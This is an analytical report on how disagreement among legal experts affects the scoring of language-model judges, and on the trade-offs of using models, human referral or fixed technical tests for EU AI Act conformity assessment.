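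Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each pairing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, agreement, measured by alpha, rose when the model replaced a person. This is further evidence that expert agreement doesn't set a ceiling for models, since the model agreed with people more closely than they agreed with one another.

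One of the datasets had independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether models that passed the test were accurate. People labelled the dataset's small photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test therefore worked well on photographs of animals and vehicles, whose correct labels are rarely disputed. None of the 20 datasets covers law, so it is less clear how well the test would work on questions that divide lawyers.

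### When more than one reading is defensible

The discussion so far has assumed that when experts disagree, someone is wrong. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating variation in labels as noise around a single truth, and Braun makes much the same objection for legal texts. If 60% of competent lawyers think a complaints portal with locked name and address fields keeps drafts "editable" and 40% think it does not, there may be no mistake to correct.

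Even then, a model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If lawyers split 60/40 on the portal, two chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives the majority's answer matches a random lawyer 60% of the time. The highest possible score against one randomly chosen expert is the average size of the majority. In Martínez's study of disputed legal texts, the average majority was 77.3%, while two lawyers would agree on perhaps 65% of the questions or slightly more. A model that always took the majority's side could score about ten points above the lawyers' agreement with each other.

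Such a score would be a poor measure of how well the model represented legal opinion. A model that answered "editable" in 60% of runs and "not editable" in 40% would reproduce the lawyers' split exactly, but it would agree with a randomly chosen lawyer only 52% of the time. The alternative annotator test also favours the majority's answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score.

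Majority labels also discard information that users may need. A system that four out of ten experts would fail and a system that none would fail are both labelled "compliant". A cautious provider might want to review anything that at least 20% of experts would fail, while a regulator with few staff might start with cases that 80% would fail. Neither could apply its threshold to a dataset of majority labels.

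A model can instead be scored against the full spread of answers, but *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further difficulty. Experts usually have to choose one answer, even if they think two are reasonable. The paper calls this forced choice and compares it with asking for a response set, which contains every answer the expert considers reasonable.

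Suppose two panels of ten lawyers have to answer "yes" or "no" about the portal, and both split six to four for "yes". In the divided panel, six lawyers think only "yes" is reasonable and four think only "no" is. In the undecided panel, all ten think both answers are reasonable, and six happen to pick "yes". The votes are identical, but a lawyer advising the company would want to know which situation applied.

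To score a model on response sets, Guerdan and colleagues calculate the share of people who accept each answer and compare it with the model's figure for that answer. They square the differences and add them up, so 0 is a perfect score. The shares are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" on the divided panel, and 1 for both answers on the undecided panel.

| Model's response | Error against the divided panel | Error against the undecided panel |
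|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Both are reasonable | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The better response depends on which panel is right about the law, which cannot be determined from the forced choices. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The model chosen by its agreement with forced choices sometimes performed 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

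Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. If a dataset already contains forced choices, researchers can collect response sets for a small part of it and use them to estimate the response sets for the rest. In compliance work, assessors could mark a requirement as met, not met or arguable. They would first need a chance to correct slips, as the students labelling EU provisions had. Otherwise, a model could gain credit for reproducing careless errors.

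Scoring a model against the spread of expert opinion also takes more experts than most legal studies can afford. If 30% of lawyers favour a minority reading, three randomly chosen lawyers will all give the majority reading about 34% of the time, which makes the question look settled. The minority reading will win the vote about 22% of the time. Three experts per question are enough to estimate the overall level of disagreement in a dataset, but not the spread of opinion on any one question.

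Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter version of their test for cases where the aim is to preserve disagreement. In this version, a model fails if it makes a panel much less or much more consistent. Greater consistency would be an advantage in ordinary labelling, but on a provision with two defensible readings, it could mean that the results no longer include one of them.

### When experts are wrong together

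The worked example also assumed that experts make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all trained with the same manual, which leads them all to the wrong answer on one question in ten. If each expert is independently right on 94.4% of the other questions, each is still right on 85% overall.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert is right | 85% | 85% |
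| Two experts agree | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| A perfect model matches the majority of three | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| A model as accurate as the experts matches the majority | 80.7% | 94.3%, if it makes the same shared mistake |

The manual's mistake raises agreement among the experts by 16 points without making any of them more accurate. The perfect model now scores below the experts' agreement with each other, and below a model that has learned the mistake. Leaving out one expert does not fix this, because the remaining experts make the mistake too. The perfect model would match each of them 85% of the time and the left-out expert would match them 90.6% of the time, so without an allowance, the perfect model would fail the alternative annotator test.

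Australian nursing-home inspectors agreed closely with one another, but on their first visits they consistently missed errors in giving out medicines. A model trained on their ratings would have learned to pass homes with high error rates, and it would have scored well when tested against those ratings.

Omar and colleagues simulated a bias shared by people and models. Their test still passed worse models less than 5% of the time, but they describe shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. Detecting this bias requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a court ruling or errors that researchers planted in the material. A second panel that trained separately can also help, although both panels may have learned the same mistake from the same legal commentary.

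Models can also make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 85% of the time, their majority verdict is right 93.9% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 85% of the time when they all make the same ones. The three lenient models on AIReg-Bench mostly gave the same verdicts, so they were closer to the second case.

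## What the evidence means for automated compliance checks on AI systems

Under the EU AI Act, most high-risk systems will reach the market after a single assessment, usually by the provider itself. If the assessor uses a model that makes a mistake it learned from experts or shares with other models, the mistake may go unnoticed until an authority investigates.

### Who decides that a system complies

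The Act calls this a conformity assessment, and the procedure depends on why the system counts as high-risk. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system and documentation without any outside party, then declares that they comply.

Biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, are the exception in Annex III. Their providers need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, unless they have fully applied the relevant technical standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

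These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The AI Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A system on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of December 2026, no provider has had to complete one of these assessments.

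The delay happened mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the regulation, timely standards and guidance would reduce "the risk of divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules". EU legislators therefore expect assessors to disagree if they have only the Act's text.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

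A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*, and if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but no others, according to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*.

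With a harmonised standard, an assessor can check whether a provider did what the standard prescribes instead of deciding whether its data is "sufficiently representative". An authority can still find a breach, but it must first rebut the presumption of conformity that comes from following the standard.

The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which sets out how providers should organise their quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Quality management falls under Article 17, so the standard does not settle the questions that divided the experts in AIReg-Bench, which concerned Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15.

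Work on other standards has been slow. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 and proposed that a small drafting group finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each finished standard must still pass the Commission's review before it creates a presumption of conformity.

### How disagreement adds up

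A provider has to meet all the requirements, so small disagreements about each one add up. Suppose two assessors agree on each of five articles 85% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they agree on all five for 44% of systems (0.85⁵).

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. Assessors will find something to disagree about under every article when a system is badly documented, but may have no doubts about a simple one. The more the disagreements cluster in the same systems, the more often assessors agree on the other systems.

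| Where the disagreements fall | Systems on which the assessors agree about all five articles |
|---|---|
| Never more than one per system | 25% |
| Independently | 44% |
| Mostly in the harder half of systems (72% agreement per article, against 98% in the easier half) | 55% |
| On all five articles of the same systems | 85% |

AIReg-Bench cannot show which row is closest to reality, because each of its excerpts covers a single article.

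Assessors can also disagree about an article and still reach the same overall verdict. One might fail a system under Article 10 and the other under Article 14, and both would keep it off the market. If each assessor finds that systems meet 85% of the articles, the two reach the same overall verdict on 67% of systems, assuming their verdicts on different articles are independent. But the second assessor would fail 37% of the systems that the first one passes.

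Differences in strictness make this worse. Suppose the assessors still disagree on 15% of articles, but the same one is always stricter. The lenient assessor passes 92.5% of articles and the strict one 77.5%. If a system must pass all five articles, the lenient assessor passes 68% of systems and the strict one 28%. Since providers that need a notified body can choose which one to use, they have a good reason to find out which are lenient. Providers that assess themselves can choose between automated checkers in the same way.

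### Disagreement about the risk class

Before checking a system against individual articles, someone has to decide whether it is high-risk. A mistake in that decision matters more than a mistake about one article, because a provider that wrongly concludes its system is not high-risk will skip all the high-risk requirements.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German AI initiative, sorted 106 AI systems used in companies according to the drafts of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not tell for the remaining 40%. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

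The study measured uncertainty rather than disagreement between assessors. As a rough guide, two advisers who agreed on all the clear cases and guessed independently on the rest would disagree on about 20% of the systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which includes these systems, notes that the analysis predates Article 6(3), the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. It adds that some classifications were unclear because of missing information about the system, which a provider assessing its own system could supply.

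The appliedAI Institute's newer *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* left fewer cases open. It classified the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI startups and left 69 (11%) unresolved. It found 142 high-risk cases, so between 23% and 34% of the sample was high-risk, depending on the unresolved cases. There may be fewer open cases because the final text of the Act is clearer than the drafts, but the two samples differ too much to be sure. The newer study also used a language model to help with the classification, and a model may classify cases that lawyers would have left open.

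Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched or tracked 78 employees of a large industrial company as they classified their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who used the final version, 21 struggled with particular questions. Nine of those 21 mentioned the question about whether another EU product law required an outside assessment of their system. To answer it, they would have needed to know the scope and procedures of up to 20 other laws.

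In an earlier round with 11 employees, several misread the question about prohibited practices. They thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, so they often classified it wrongly. A better question could prevent this mistake. Confusion about the term "safety component" was harder to fix, because the Act's definition was vague and differed from the one in EU machinery law. The term matters because AI that serves as a safety component can be high-risk.

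The European Union has since conceded that the definition was not clear enough and amended it. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone.

The amendment helps but leaves room for disagreement. One of the systems in Schnitzer and colleagues' study automatically controls heating and ventilation to keep people in a building comfortable, which is not a safety function. If the same system ventilated a laboratory that handles solvents, one assessor might say that its failure would endanger people, and another might say that the laboratory's gas alarms make harm too unlikely to count. The Commission published draft guidelines with examples of high-risk systems in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according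 to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

### Two reviews of the same hiring audits

New York City already enforces Local Law 144, which applies to employers that rely heavily on automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compare the rates. For example, if a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results. Two public bodies have checked the same group of companies.

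The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If those problems were at 17 different companies, including the one the city had identified, the two reviews would have agreed on 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa would be about 0.06, barely above chance. Agreement would be higher if some companies had several problems.

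Most of this gap probably came from a careless first review. The Comptroller found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But the Comptroller identified only potential breaches, and a closer review might find that some were not breaches. The comparison therefore shows how much two official reviews can differ, but not how many of the companies broke the law.

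Prescribing a calculation does not guarantee that reviewers will agree. Local Law 144 specifies what auditors must compute, but reviewers still have to decide whether an audit is complete and whether the law covers the tool. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A checker that reads only the company's website cannot determine how much weight the company's recruiters give to the tool's score. The department has agreed to add interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

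### Three ways to automate the check

A compliance checker can leave the decision to a model, use a model to decide which questions people should answer, or replace judgment with fixed technical tests. With any of these designs, someone is harmed when the checker passes a system that breaks the law (a false pass) or fails one that complies (a false alarm).

| Design | Who bears a false pass | Who bears a false alarm | How a developer could please the checker |
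|---|---|---|---|
| A model issues verdicts | People affected by the system, and later the provider if an authority finds the breach | The provider, which may delay or redesign a lawful system | Rewrite the documentation until it passes |
| A model sends contested items to people | People affected by breaches that the model treats as routine | Mainly the reviewers, who waste time on clear cases | Make a doubtful point look routine |
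| Fixed technical tests | People harmed in ways the tests do not measure | Providers of lawful but unusual systems | Tune the system to the tests |

### A model that issues verdicts

The main attraction of this design is its lower cost. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment under the Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, a burden that is heaviest for small companies. A model can read the same documentation in minutes, and the "Inspector" that Marino and Lane propose would reread it every time the system changes.

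On AIReg-Bench, the best models agreed with the expert panel about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. This supports using a model as a first check on candid documentation, but not treating a pass as final, because the planted breaches seem to have been easy to find. The benchmark also contained only high-risk systems, so a model that did well on it might still misjudge whether a system is high-risk.

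Without a model, a small provider that assesses itself may leave the job to its engineers rather than a lawyer. In the HIPAA study, computer science students approved most of the specifications that experts had rejected. A model could improve on that even if it is worse than a good lawyer, provided that the company has not chosen it because it is lenient.

Errors accumulate across articles just as disagreements do. Suppose a model detects 90% of breaches and wrongly fails 10% of the articles that a system meets. A system that complies with all five articles would get at least one false alarm 41% of the time. If a system breaches one article, the model misses the breach 10% of the time. In about a third of those cases, it also wrongly fails the system on another article, so the provider would change something that already complied and leave the real breach in place.

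The documentation is also a weak basis for judging compliance. The Act requires providers to write it to show that the system complies, so it is closer to a legal brief than to a neutral description. SafeRoute, the fictional traffic system, scored poorly because its documentation gave exact figures for its bias. A provider seeing this result might measure less, or report only a citywide average.

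A provider with access to the checker could also test one draft after another. If a non-compliant system has a 10% chance of passing with each new draft, and the chances are independent, ten drafts give it a 65% chance of passing at least once. Real drafts would not be independent, but if the checker gives reasons for its verdicts, the provider can see what to change and use a language model to rewrite the draft with little effort.

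AIReg-Bench does not test whether models can detect documentation that hides a problem, because its planted breaches don't rely on lies or omissions. An authority could make deception harder by keeping every draft that a provider submits and comparing the final one with the system's logs, source code and test results. It could also interview staff, as human assessors do.

### A model that sends contested items to people

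On the French Civil Code benchmark, models made more errors on questions where experts had disagreed. A checker that sent those questions to people would therefore put human effort where it is most useful. It would also record which provisions have more than one defensible reading, information that a pass or fail result would hide.

Choosing which items to send for human review is difficult. The French models were as confident on disputed pairs as on undisputed ones, and in AIReg-Bench, experts rarely flagged the excerpts they disagreed about. Agreement among several models is also a poor signal if they are lenient in the same way. A better rule would send an item for review if its verdict changes when the question is reworded, if the provision has divided experts before, or if evidence is missing.

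People should also check a random sample of the items that the model classifies as routine. If 5% of the model's verdicts on these items are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Without such a sample, the authority would learn only about mistakes on items that the model had flagged as doubtful.

Referring even a small share of judgments to people would involve them in most assessments. If each of a system's five article-level judgments has an independent 15% chance of referral, 56% of systems will have at least one article that needs human review. People would still save time because they would review an average of 0.75 articles per system instead of five. Reading only the referred articles may give them too little context, because a weakness in the data under Article 10 can affect accuracy under Article 15.

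Referral to an expert should be automatic. Participants in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, yet only six of the 67 clicked the button for the expert's contact details. Some may not have needed help, and others may have needed it without realising, like the employees who mistook a question for one about misuse and answered it confidently.

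Reviewers should also record their own judgment before they see the model's, so that they don't simply accept its verdict.

A developer would want to keep doubtful points away from the reviewers. It could describe a weak safeguard in the Act's own vocabulary, or word the product description to avoid the high-risk category. The amended definition of a safety component makes the second approach tempting because the provider determines the system's intended purpose. If software slows a machine when someone comes near, the provider could describe it as a tool for "smoother operation". The rule about dangerous failures should still cover it, but only if the reviewer learns what happens when the software fails.

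### Fixed technical tests

The third design settles most questions of interpretation in advance. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act's broad principles into technical requirements for language models and matched these to existing benchmarks. For example, they turned technical robustness and safety into tests of how a model behaves under attack or when its input changes. They then ran the tests on 12 models. The smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and nearly all 12 did poorly on fairness and diversity.

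Two assessors who run the same tests on the same system should get nearly the same scores. Much of the disagreement about whether a system meets a requirement therefore moves to an earlier stage, when someone chooses the tests and the pass marks. Studies of agreement between assessors cannot show whether that choice was right. To find out, researchers would need to ask lawyers independently whether a given score satisfies a given article.

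For SafeRoute, a fixed test could require that predicted risk in any part of the city be no more than 10% too low. The system was 17% too low in the outlying districts, so every assessor using the test would fail it, whereas the three experts gave it a 2 and two 3s. But Article 10 doesn't set a 10% limit. A provider could also pass by raising every prediction in those districts by a fifth, which would correct the average without making the system any better at telling dangerous roads from safe ones.

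Guldimann and colleagues state that their results have no legal force, and they found that some benchmarks, including those for privacy, are too simple to support firm conclusions. Other requirements have no adequate test. Their example is the principle that AI should allow "appropriate traceability and explainability", because researchers lack good tools for explaining large models and the text does not specify how much explanation is appropriate. They also observe that legislators leave such terms open on purpose so that judges can exercise discretion. If a test has a fixed pass mark, whoever wrote the test exercises that discretion instead.

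Training a system on a benchmark might help it pass, whereas well-written documentation will not. COMPL-AI's tests are open source, so any developer can train a system on them. Keeping some test questions secret would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to criticise the test.

Harmonised standards raise similar issues with much greater legal consequences. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, whereas failing a COMPL-AI test has no legal effect. If a standard misses a kind of harm, the people who suffer it will have to persuade an authority to question that presumption, so it matters who sits on the drafting committees. The EU Ombudsman has asked how transparent and inclusive the drafting process is, and the European Commission replied that it reviews each standard before publishing the reference.

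Tests work best for requirements that are close to measurements, such as whether a system keeps logs or how often its predictions are wrong. They are a poor substitute for judgment about whether a remaining risk is acceptable, for which a provider could reasonably use a model with human reviewers.

### One model for everyone

If every provider and authority used the same model with the same instructions, similar companies would mostly get the same verdict and would no longer search for a lenient assessor. This consistency is one of the Act's aims, and it would be an improvement on assessment by separate authorities in 27 member states.

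If every national authority used the same model, a misreading would no longer be confined to one country. If each of 27 authorities independently had a 10% chance of misreading any given provision, about three would get each provision wrong on average. For 94% of provisions, at least one authority would disagree with the rest, so a company active in several countries would notice, complain and perhaps go to court. A single model that misread 10% of provisions would make the same number of mistakes on average, but each would affect all 27 countries, with no disagreement between authorities to reveal it.

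For example, if a model accepted a warning to users as a sufficient remedy for biased data, every provider with that problem would learn that a warning is enough, and people poorly represented in the data would be worse off across all of those providers' systems. The providers would have no reason to appeal, and the people affected might never know that a model had assessed the systems.

One advantage of a shared model is that a mistake is easy to correct once someone finds it, because changing one model is quicker than retraining 27 authorities. But an update can also introduce a new misreading everywhere at once. Authorities could guard against this by running each new version on old cases, including some that courts have decided, and having people examine every verdict that changes.

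Adding more models would not help if they all make the same mistake. A better safeguard would be an independent group of lawyers who regularly assess a few systems without seeing any model's verdict.

A harmonised standard can spread a misreading of the law as widely as a model can, but lawyers can read the standard and object before anyone applies it. With a model, they can usually only infer the interpretation from its verdicts. An authority could have the model write out its interpretation of each provision, publish the result for comment, and then check whether the model's verdicts on new cases match it.
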